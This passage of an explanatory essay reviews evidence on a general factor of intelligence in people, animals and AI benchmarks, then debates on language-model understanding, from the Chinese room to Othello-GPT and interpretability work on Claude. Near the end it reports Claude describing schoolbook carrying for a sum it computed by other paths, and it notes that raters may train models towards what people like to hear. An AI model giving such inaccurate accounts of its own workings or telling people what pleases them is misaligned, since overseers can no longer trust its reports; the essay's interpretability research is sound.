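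If vocabulary and reasoning are the only abilities and M is 0.5 in both directions, a child whose limits are both 10 will reach 20 on both. A child with a limit of 13 for vocabulary and 10 for reasoning will reach 24 and 22. The second child reasons better than the first, although their reasoning limits are the same. Across many children, scores will therefore correlate even if the limits are unrelated.

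A simple version of this model predicts the same pattern of scores as a simple one-factor model, so testing people once cannot distinguish the two. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017), Rogier Kievit and colleagues therefore tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. Those with better vocabularies made larger gains in reasoning, and better reasoners made larger gains in vocabulary. Mutualism fitted the changes better than the rival models did. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same in 227 children aged six to eight.

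These studies are good evidence that two important abilities help each other. They do not show that this effect is the only source of the general factor, and van der Maas and colleagues accept that all three explanations may be partly right.

### General factors in animals

Researchers can test animals to find out whether the pattern depends on language or schooling. They give many individuals of one species the same set of tasks and check whether those that do well on one also do well on others. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* lists reports of general factors in mice, dogs, non-human primates and some birds, typically accounting for around 40% of the variance. *A Modular Mind* gives a range of 23% to 44% for mice, which is not far from the human figure.

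Some of these reports deserve less weight than others. According to *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, the usual criteria are that all tasks load positively on one factor and that this factor accounts for more than 30% of the variance. That threshold is too low for a small set of tasks under principal component analysis, because the first component of any three tasks accounts for at least a third of the variance, even if the tasks are unrelated.

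Comparisons between species are harder to interpret than comparisons within one. Some primate species do better than others on many tasks at once. This might mean that the tasks depend on shared mechanisms, but it might also have another cause, such as some species being more at ease with experimenters. *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, a study of cotton-top tamarins, therefore calls for detailed work on differences within a species.

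Krakauer notes that the argument about correlation and cause now extends to many species, citing a 2017 review by Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik. Some scientists hold that minds consist mostly of specialised modules that evolved separately, citing brain damage that impairs one ability and spares others. Such cases show that abilities have partly separate mechanisms, but those mechanisms could still share processes or influence each other's growth. A general factor may also have different causes in different species. For instance, people may rely more on working out rules, and other animals on learning by association.

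Mice can do far fewer kinds of things than people, yet they can have a general factor of similar strength. The factor reflects how consistently some mice do better than others across a set of tasks, not how wide a range of tasks mice can handle.

### What analyses of AI benchmarks found

Researchers look for a general factor in AI by treating each model like a person taking tests, with benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) as the tests.

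In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found mostly positive correlations between tasks, averaging 0.56. But to explain the results, they needed three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and predicting text. Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better but predict text worse, which suggests that these abilities do not always rise together. The researchers warned that their sample of models was small and the statistical fit was poor, though a second method gave similar factors.

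Two larger studies found a more dominant general dimension. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that one component captured nearly 80% of the variance and three captured about 97%. Ilić and Gignac collected scores for 3,862 models in March 2024 and kept 591 after removing those that were too similar. The average correlation was 0.73. They had expected four broad abilities beneath the general factor, but that structure did not work. They settled on a general factor plus one for knowledge and reading.

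The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. A factor can appear only if some of the tests measure it, and Burnell and colleagues included several direct measures of text prediction, which the two later studies left out. *ADELE technical blog* similarly argues that the tests have to cover most of the relevant abilities before such an analysis can reveal how they are organised.

The research organisation Epoch AI has since analysed newer models in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). It used data from an index that combined 39 benchmarks, keeping only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance in scores. In a separate analysis of 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks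 in different categories. Krakauer's analysis, published in April 2026, covered 39 models, but only 19 had scores on all five of his main benchmarks.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% for three factors together |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% for the first component |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% for the general factor |
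| Epoch AI | Not stated | Up to 39 | About 50% for the first component |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% for the first component |

These percentages are not directly comparable, because the methods and tests differ, but the correlations among AI models seem stronger than those among people. Ilić and Gignac considered whether this was only because their tests were long, since longer tests give more reliable scores. Among tests with 52 or fewer questions, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still higher than the human figure. Using only verbal tests, with none of spatial ability, could also have raised the correlations, but verbal tests given to people correlate at only about 0.55 to 0.60.

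### Why the scores of AI models rise together

Scores on different skills correlate across AI models partly because models have improved over time. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 at almost anything, so a sample that contains both will show strong correlations even between unrelated skills. Epoch AI warns of this in its own results. Krakauer tried to correct for it by comparing each model's score with the score expected for its release date. The first component's share of the variance then fell from 90% to 77%, so progress over time does not fully explain the correlations.

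Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024. The later figure comes from only four models, which he accepts is too few to confirm a change.

His evidence that models trade one skill for another is also weaker than it looks. After subtracting the general component, he found that the remaining scores had an average correlation of −0.24. But when five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, the subtraction alone produces an average correlation close to −0.25, even if no skill comes at the expense of another. This is because each model's five remainders must add up to about zero, so a model that is above expectation on one benchmark has to be below it on others.

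Larger models also tend to score higher. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's number of parameters and its general factor score, with most of the gain coming below about 10 billion parameters. Burnell and colleagues found that larger models did better on all three of their factors. Ruan and colleagues studied families of models that differ in size but share a training recipe. Within each family, the first component rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in training compute, which is the amount of calculation used in training.

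Even if compute looks like the single cause that Spearman was searching for, it is external to the models and does not imply that they have a single general ability. An extra year of school might raise a pupil's marks in history, chemistry and French because she has learned more of each. Extra training could likewise improve many separate skills at once.

Shared training data could have a similar effect. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text that cover law, medicine and history together. A model that retains more of this text will do better on tests of all three. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the three groups of knowledge tests (law and ethics, health, and miscellaneous facts) correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. Many of the models were also adapted from the same few originals, so they were not independent in the way people taking a test are. Ilić and Gignac leave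 open whether their factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a system has already learned.

Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" and a "contingent" explanation for why the abilities of AI models rise together. In the deep explanation, a single ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. The contingent explanation is that the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

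One piece of evidence for the contingent explanation is a second, much smaller component in Epoch AI's data. Models score high on it if they are good at operating software but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest scorers were all versions of Claude. Epoch AI took this as a hint that Anthropic had invested in coding agents and that the benefits had not fully spread to mathematics. It called the evidence weak, and the component was only borderline significant. A better test would be to measure how models do on an unusual task that no developer has trained them for. This is hard to arrange because outsiders rarely know what the training data contained.

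### From a general factor to general intelligence

Even a perfect correlation would not show that AI models have general intelligence. Suppose three models take two tests, on which most people score above 80:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 10 |
| Model B | 70 | 15 |
| Model C | 90 | 20 |

The three models' scores on the two tests lie exactly on a rising straight line, so the correlation is 1 and a single component accounts for all of the variance. Yet all three models are badly incompetent at whatever the second test measures. A correlation depends only on how the models differ from each other, not on how far they are from a human score.

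Systems can also be excellent at every task without showing a general factor. If three systems scored 97, 98 and 99 on one test and 98, 97 and 98 on another, the correlation between the tests would be zero, so there would be no general factor.

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* gives the underlying reason, which is that the general factor describes a population, not the generality of any one member. A single AI system with no others to compare it to would have no general factor, however many things it could do. The result also depends on which systems are in the sample. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any person but can do nothing else. If researchers added it and other specialised programs to a sample of language models, the correlations between Go and other tasks would fall or turn negative, even though the language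 models would be as capable as before.

Ilić and Gignac cite a proposal to define artificial general intelligence by positive correlations between abilities instead of by human-level performance. This is consistent with how psychologists talk about people, since a general factor is present among people of low ability as well as high. But a group of very weak models could meet this definition, so it is not what most people mean when they ask whether AI has general intelligence.

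The general factor is more useful for prediction. Ruan and colleagues report that they accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from simple benchmark scores of models weaker than GPT-3.5. Such predictions should also work for tasks that developers never trained for if the deep explanation is right, which would be evidence of breadth, but they will fail on tasks that developers haven't worked on if the contingent explanation is right.

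Neither explanation implies that one system's abilities are equally strong. On the Hendrycks test, for example, GPT-5 matched or beat GPT-4 on every ability but scored zero for storing new memories. To measure this unevenness, researchers have to compare a system's scores with human scores across tasks, as a jaggedness index does.

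## Arguments over whether language models understand meaning

Test scores record how often a model answers correctly, and a general factor only summarises those scores, so neither shows whether the model understands the words it processes. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a survey of 480 researchers in language processing. Of those who replied, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed that a model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, could understand language "in some non-trivial sense". The disagreement is partly about the models and partly about what "understand" means.

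### Four senses of "understand"

People who argue about language models use the word in at least four senses, which the word "coconut" can illustrate.

| Sense | What it involves for "coconut" |
|---|---|
| Correct use | Putting the word in sensible sentences |
| Reference | Talking about actual coconuts |
| Working concept | Explaining why a coconut floats, or judging whether half a shell would hold soup |
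| Conscious meaning | Having an experience of what the word means |

Even people can refer to something and use the word for it correctly without having a working concept of it. For example, a patient whose doctor mentions her thymus can refer to the gland and ask sensible questions about it without being able to explain what it does.

Mitchell and Krakauer report a similar argument from critics, who say that understanding "tickle" means connecting the word to a sensation, which a language model has never had. If so, a model lacks the conscious meaning of "tickle", but it could still have a working concept and know, for example, that people can't easily tickle themselves. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes a framework for this practical kind of understanding. A tester chooses the questions and decides which answers and explanations are good enough, but such a test could not detect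 conscious meaning.

### The Chinese room

*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) argues against "strong AI", Searle's name for the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. One of its examples is a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. If a man in a story finds his hamburger burnt and storms out of the restaurant without paying, such a program can answer that he did not eat it, although the story doesn't say so.

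Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined that he was locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to which others, and he identifies them only by shape. Unknown to him, the writing contains a story and questions about it, and he is handing out the answers. If the rules are good enough, nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

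1. If running a program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran the right program would understand Chinese.
2. Searle runs the program in the room and understands no Chinese.
3. Running a program is therefore not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle argued that a program's symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics". The program has rules for combining the symbols, but nothing makes them about anything. He accepted that understanding comes in degrees (he understood English better than French, and French better than German), but he thought a computer had none.

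In the Chinese Room argument, the machine uses words correctly, but its words don't refer to anything. The argument also relies on conscious meaning, because readers check its second premise by imagining being in the room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates understanding from consciousness, noting that a robot might have consciousness, beliefs and desires without understanding language. One could also hold that a program creates understanding without creating consciousness.

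Defenders of the "systems reply" reject the first premise. They say that Searle is only one component, like a computer's processor, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and notes. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so neither would the system.

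A process inside a person can have an ability that the person lacks. Suppose someone who has never heard of chess memorises a chess program written as rules about numbers and carries it out in his head. The procedure beats strong players, though he doesn't know that he is playing. This doesn't show that the process understands chess, or that the Chinese system understands Chinese, but it does mean that the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether the system understands it. Searle's better objection is that defenders of the systems reply have only the system's answers as evidence that it understands, and he was questioning whether answers are enough.

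The size of modern models also makes Searle's Chinese room hard to judge by intuition. GPT-3 needs roughly one multiplication per parameter to produce a token, so a man doing one multiplication a second would need about 5,500 years per token. Searle could answer that more rules are still only rules, but this is a claim about syntax, and imagining the man in the room adds little support to it.

In the robot reply, the computer controls a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols are connected to things. Searle answered that some of the symbols entering the room might come from a camera, and some of those leaving it might move a robot's legs, without the man in the room knowing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* links the robot reply to causal theories of reference, which hold that a word refers to something because of a causal connection between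 the two. If such a theory is right, the man doesn't need to know about the connection. The robot reply therefore works well as an answer about reference but poorly as one about conscious meaning. Searle also pointed out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough by itself.

Searle accepted that machines can think, because he considered brains to be such machines. He left it to science to discover whether machines made of other materials could think too. His argument does not limit how well a program can perform, because the man in the room answers every question correctly. If Searle is right, a program could succeed in every environment in Legg and Hutter's measure without understanding anything.

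### The machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) described a machine that uses a look-up table to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says, and argued that it has no intelligence. He was arguing against the definition of intelligence as simply the capacity to give such replies, an idea that had attracted some philosophers and AI researchers.

Block observed that people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. A very large team of programmers could in principle list every conversation in which one side always replies sensibly, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the user responds, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and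 prints the fourth line of one of them. Its replies are always sensible, but Block wrote that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every reply. He concluded that sensible replies are not enough for intelligence, which also depends on how a system produces them.

Block compared the machine to a man named Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and appears to be a genius. Jones uses each grandmaster's moves against the other, so his games are excellent only because of his opponents' skill.

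Block used "intelligence" to mean thought or reason, which is closest to having a working concept. His machine uses words perfectly without being intelligent in this sense. This is an effective objection to defining understanding by conversation alone.

No one could build the machine, because there are too many possible conversations. Block supposed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them. That allows (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, different strings of sentences, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied to this objection that a definition has to hold in every possible case, so an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute it.

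He is right about definitions, but people who talk to a chatbot want to know what a real system is doing. A language model can't be looking up every reply, as Maudlin's remark about the size of such a table implies. To answer messages that nobody has written before, it must use regularities that hold across many conversations. That is only weak evidence of understanding, because some regularities are shallow. Block suggested that a smaller table combined with conversational tricks might do as well as most people in such a test.

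The definition could also require that an intelligent system not need resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block considered this condition and replied that accepting it means accepting his conclusion, since it concerns what happens inside the system. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the original machine's lack of intelligence lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

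Block wrote that if designers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own rather than its designers'. Language models are somewhere between this case and the table of prewritten replies. Nobody writes their answers in advance, but they learn from text that people wrote, and some of their answers repeat it.

### The octopus on the cable

Searle and Block both imagined machines that answer perfectly. Bender and Koller (2020) went further in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning and that a sufficiently sensitive test would reveal this failure.

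They define meaning as the relation between an expression and the communicative intent behind it, which is what a speaker wants to achieve by using it. To understand an utterance is to work out that intent. Since intents usually concern things outside language, the argument is mainly about reference:

1. Meaning connects linguistic form, such as marks or sounds, with something outside language.
2. A model trained only to predict text receives only form.
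3. Form alone does not carry enough information for a learner to work out what it is connected with.
4. Such a model therefore cannot learn meaning.

In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting what B will say next. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

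The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus, which has never seen a coconut or a rope, answers "Cool idea, great job!" because B often replied like that. A finds the answer meaningful, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. When a bear then attacks A, who has only some sticks, she begs for advice on making a weapon, but the octopus can't help her.

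Bender and Koller typed a message like A's into GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots routinely give relevant answers to practical questions of this kind. This may be because they have learned from something other than text, or because models can learn more from text than the third premise allows.

The first explanation is at least partly right. Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems trained only to predict text. They accepted that a model might learn some meaning from photographs, from signs of whether a conversation succeeded or from examples that state how two pieces of text are related. Chatbots now also train on human ratings and programming tasks in which a computer runs the code. The octopus argument therefore applies at most to the first stage of GPT-6 Astra's and Claude's training, and doesn't show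 that either model fails to understand meaning.

The third premise is doubtful even there, because what people write depends on how the world is. Suppose the messages on the cable give the lengths of the straight roads between three towns: 30 kilometres from Arden to Birch, 40 from Birch to Calder, and 50 from Calder to Arden. The octopus could work out that the two roads from Birch meet at a right angle, because 30² + 40² = 50². With enough distances, it could draw a map and advise a traveller about a journey nobody had mentioned, though it could not point to Arden. A learner can therefore form a working concept from the structure in text without learning which things the words refer to.

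Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that a network trained to predict text accurately is "learning a world model". In the Yale Review essay that quotes him, Mitchell agrees that language captures an enormous amount about the world, but argues that the models' strange errors show that any world models they have are unlike ours. Thought experiments can't settle whether a particular network has a world model; that requires experiments on the network itself.

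Bender and Koller also cite studies of how children learn language. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German, and toddlers learned a new word from someone who was paying attention to the same object but not from someone speaking behind a screen. These studies are good evidence that children need interaction, but weak evidence about a machine trained on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes.

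The claim is also difficult to test. Bender and Koller discuss models that learn to translate from separate text in two languages, without any paired sentences. They write that if such models became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, this might show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That is consistent with their definition of meaning, but if they treated every success this way, no performance could count as evidence that a model trained on text had learned meaning.

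### The stochastic parrot

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the sceptical view its best-known name. The paper describes a language model as a system that haphazardly stitches together sequences of words from its training data, according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means involving chance.

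Skeptics explain the appearance of meaning by what readers do. People habitually form an idea of who wrote a text and what the writer wanted, even when a machine produced it. An early case was ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist by looking for key words. As Block describes it, a user who typed "My father is afraid of everybody" might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Feeling understood by a machine is therefore poor evidence that it understands, though it is not evidence that it doesn't.

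The parrot description combines several claims, and different findings would count against each. Bender, Gebru and colleagues deny that a language model's text reflects any model of the world. They would be wrong if researchers found an internal representation of some situation and showed that changing it changes the language model's answers to match. They also deny that the text reflects any model of the reader's state of mind. Researchers would have evidence against this if they found that a language model keeps an internal record of what a user believes and uses it to select what to explain.

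The claim about stitching is vaguer. It may mean only that models arrange familiar words in new orders, which is also true of human writers. If it means that models recombine passages they have seen, then correct solutions to new problems are evidence against it. AI systems have earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Mitchell notes in The Yale Review, and that success is hard to describe as haphazard. Failures on slightly altered problems are evidence for the claim.

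Of the claims made by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, the denial that language models have communicative intent is the hardest to test. They argue that a model can't have such intent because its training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. But a training process can produce abilities that its data do not contain. Natural selection, for example, favours whatever helps animals to leave offspring, and it has produced animals that communicate. In a footnote, they suggest distinguishing communicative intent from a program that merely steers a model towards a topic or style by asking whether the system, or the organisation running it, is accountable for the truth of what it says. This is a reasonable question about a chatbot, but the answer depends on law and custom as well as on what the model can do.

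### How a model's words might have meaning

Other researchers have proposed ways a language model's words could have meaning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that the octopus argument assumes that reference determines meaning. In their view, much of a concept's meaning is its conceptual role, or how it relates to other concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the examples of justice, prime numbers and quarks, which nobody learns about by having them pointed out. Someone who understands "prime number" knows that 7 is prime and 9 is not, and that every whole number above 1 is either prime or a product of primes. A model could learn all of this from text.

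Piantadosi and Hill add that nobody can tell from a model's design, training data or training goal whether it has such concepts, so researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. A model could therefore have these concepts even if it was only trained to predict the next word, and fluent conversation is not enough to show that it does.

Conceptual role is less convincing for words about physical things. A learner that had only text could know that most people write with the right hand, and that the heart lies slightly to the left, yet have no way to tell which of two hands was the right one, because text could only describe the difference in more words. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) similarly argues that inferentialism, a related theory that explains a word's meaning by the inferences it supports, also needs some interaction with the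 world. This matters much less for mathematics, since most of what there is to know about numbers is how they relate to each other.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a model may not need its own contact with the world for its words to refer to things. They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as the word's history. A student can refer to Giuseppe Peano, a mathematician who died in 1932, while knowing almost nothing about him, because she learned the name from people who had learned it from others, in a chain that goes back to Peano. If waves happened to leave marks spelling "Peano" on a beach, the marks would refer to nobody. A model learns from text whose words have the kind of history that lets the student refer to Peano, and Mandelkern and Linzen think this may be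 enough for the model's words to refer too.

An opponent could point out that a recording of a lecture also repeats "Peano" with the right history, although only the lecturer referred to him. Unlike a recorder, a language model uses the name in new sentences, but one would need to explain why that makes the difference. If history is enough, the words in GPT-2's useless reply to the bear message also referred, just as anyone's words do. A completely incompetent system can refer in this sense, so a sceptic could accept that language models do so without giving up much of their position.

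Words can also have a meaning that their speaker doesn't intend. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) discusses a doctor who accidentally says something they did not mean. If the doctor named the wrong drug, a nurse would still understand the sentence. A chatbot's sentence could likewise be meaningful English, and true or false, even if the chatbot meant nothing by it.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière distinguish five kinds of grounding. They treat referential grounding, which connects an internal state to the thing it represents, as central, and argue that training on human feedback can help to provide it. Suppose a model generates the claim that coconuts grow underground. Workers who know better rate the answer poorly, and training changes the parameters that produced it. Over many such corrections, training preserves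 the internal states that lead to true answers about coconuts. Because the workers have seen coconuts, facts about coconuts affect the model through their ratings.

This improves on the appeal to history, because it gives the world a continuing influence on what the model says. But that influence depends on the quality of the feedback. People who rate answers often reward what sounds right, so a model's internal state may come to track what people believe about coconuts, or what they like to hear. Training on programs that a computer runs is more reliable, since whether the code works doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Mollo and Millière are arguing about grounding and take no position on whether language models understand.

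Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). In a passage that *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* quotes, they call ChatGPT a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" and say that it can know, believe, desire and wonder. They start from ordinary descriptions of what ChatGPT does, such as answering questions. A system that answers questions normally knows things, they argue, and whatever knows things has beliefs. We make sense of other people by attributing a whole network of such states to them, and Cappelen and Dever think the same practice works for chatbots.

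The argument depends on its first step. Searle noted that people say a door "knows" when to open because it has a photoelectric cell, but nobody concludes that the door has beliefs. Block's table also answers questions, in the ordinary sense of the phrase. Cappelen and Dever can reply that attributing beliefs to a chatbot helps predict its behaviour across an immense range of topics, whereas attributing them to a door adds nothing to a description of its mechanism. This difference supports treating chatbots as having something like beliefs, but less strongly where their answers are erratic. If a chatbot says that a car wash needs the car to be there and then advises its user to walk, an observer can't easily tell whether it believes the car is needed.

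### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for abilities whose owner does not understand what it is doing or why. Termites, for example, build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan of the mound. Dennett thought this surprises people because they expect skill to follow from understanding, as when an engineer studies bridges and then designs one. He argued that the order is usually reversed in nature. Natural selection produced countless competent creatures before any of them understood anything.

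Dennett thought that comprehension consists of many competences working together and comes in degrees, although the phrase "competence without comprehension" may suggest that it is an extra ingredient that people have and machines lack. A six-year-old who says that her mother works in a bank knows that banks keep money but may know nothing about loans. She understands the word "bank" less well than her mother does, and there is no moment in the following years when real understanding begins.

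In his Chinese room argument, Searle accepted that people understand to different degrees but insisted that an adding machine understands nothing. He and Dennett disagreed about what these degrees measure. Dennett thought that someone who can explain a word, apply it to new cases and notice mistakes in its use has most of what understanding it involves. Searle thought a program could do all of this without its symbols being about anything.

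Dennett's approach is more useful for a dispute about competence, because it lets researchers test a working concept piece by piece. It doesn't answer Searle on conscious meaning, so it gives no reason to reject the Chinese room argument. But even readers who accept that argument need another way to predict which tasks a language model will fail at.

Mitchell and Krakauer argue that human understanding relies on compact models of what causes what, which people can learn from little data and apply to new situations. Their example is astronomy, which moved from Ptolemy's complicated system of circles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's explanation by gravity. A language model might form compact models of this kind, or it might rely on an enormous number of statistical associations, as a student might pass an examination by memorising thousands of worked answers.

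Mitchell and Krakauer also ask whether associations on a large enough scale could serve the same purpose as human concepts, and whether to call the result a new, non-human form of understanding. A pluralist about intelligence would accept this label, but it would not make associations as reliable as causal models. Associations work well for cases that resemble the training data, while a correct causal model should also work for cases that don't. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick, who argues that researchers should settle such questions by studying a model's representations instead of relying on thought experiments alone.

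## What experiments show about understanding and pattern matching

Thought experiments about octopuses and look-up tables don't show what happens inside a trained network. The network might be pattern matching, which means answering from surface regularities in the training data without any model of what the words are about. Or it might have a world model, which means it represents the state of the world internally and uses that representation to produce its answers. To tell the two apart, researchers chose a board game, a world simple enough that they knew exactly what a correct representation of it would contain.

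### A board inside a network that saw only moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game, but a list of the squares played does not record these changes.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, generated 20 million Othello games of random legal moves and trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square that is empty at the start. The training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board. In games that were not in the training data, the model's first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The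 researchers also trained a copy without the quarter of all possible games that start with one particular opening. Its first choice was illegal 0.02% of the time, so it could not have been simply reproducing memorized games.

Li and colleagues then looked for the board inside the network. At each of its eight layers, Othello-GPT represents the game so far as a list of 512 numbers, called activations. They trained a much smaller network, called a probe, to work out from these numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe got 1.7% of the squares wrong. Even a network with random parameters preserves some information about the moves, so the researchers also tried probes on one. Those probes got roughly 26% of the squares wrong, which means that most of the information came from training.

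The successful probes were complicated enough that they might have been working out the board themselves from a record of the moves. Simpler probes, which could only compute weighted sums of the activations, got at least a fifth of the squares wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes how Neel Nanda and colleagues later resolved this doubt by showing that simple probes do find the board if they distinguish "mine" from "yours" instead of black from white. This encoding suits the network because it has to predict moves for both players in turn.

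But a network could store a board without using it, so Li and colleagues changed the stored board to see whether the moves changed too. In each of 1,000 positions, they picked one square and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed, such as from a white disc to a black one. They had to repeat the adjustment at several layers because later layers partly reversed it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the activations to scratch paper on which some layers are still drawing the board while others are already reading it.

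After the change, Othello-GPT predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board. It made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both missing and wrongly included moves, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. When the researchers did the same with 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the most impressive result of the study, because the network could not have learned which moves are legal on an impossible board from any game in its training data.

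Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy, so the finding does not depend on one network design. It refutes the general claim that a system trained only to predict sequences can't form a model of what the sequences are about, but it does not show that chatbots form such models of everything they discuss. The legal moves in Othello depend entirely on the board, so tracking the board greatly improves a network's predictions. Much ordinary text is easier than Othello moves to predict without knowing the underlying facts.

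### Unspoken steps inside Claude

Researchers rarely know in advance which representations to look for in a large language model. *Circuit Tracing* describes a method Anthropic developed for finding them. Researchers train a more readable substitute for parts of the model, then graph how the substitute's features affect each other and the answer. The graph describes the original model only as well as the substitute imitates it, so researchers need to check its results on the original.

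Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that it first activated features for Texas and then arrived at Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. It was combining two facts, and had not merely learned to say "Austin" after "Dallas" and "capital".

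For the sum 36 + 59, the researchers found one path that estimated the size of the answer and another that worked out its last digit, which together gave 95. When they asked the model how it had added the numbers, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Its explanation came from what people write about addition, not from its own calculation. A language model's correct explanation of how to do something is therefore poor evidence of how the model does it.

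In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported a larger set of experiments, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which change in the activations makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later, averaged over a thousand texts. They could then read a layer's activations as a short list of words the model was disposed to say.

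One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the list, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 questions that need an unspoken intermediate step. The swap produced the answer that fit the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

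The activation for "spider" might have partly encoded the number 8, in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then retrieves its number of legs.

A working concept should also help a model answer more than one kind of question. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a model's internal representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answers for China each time. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The model may handle small numbers differently,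 or the method may fail to find its representations of them.

Other experiments found that the same model can use one piece of information by two separate routes. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model then identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish, and it still detected an inserted French sentence.

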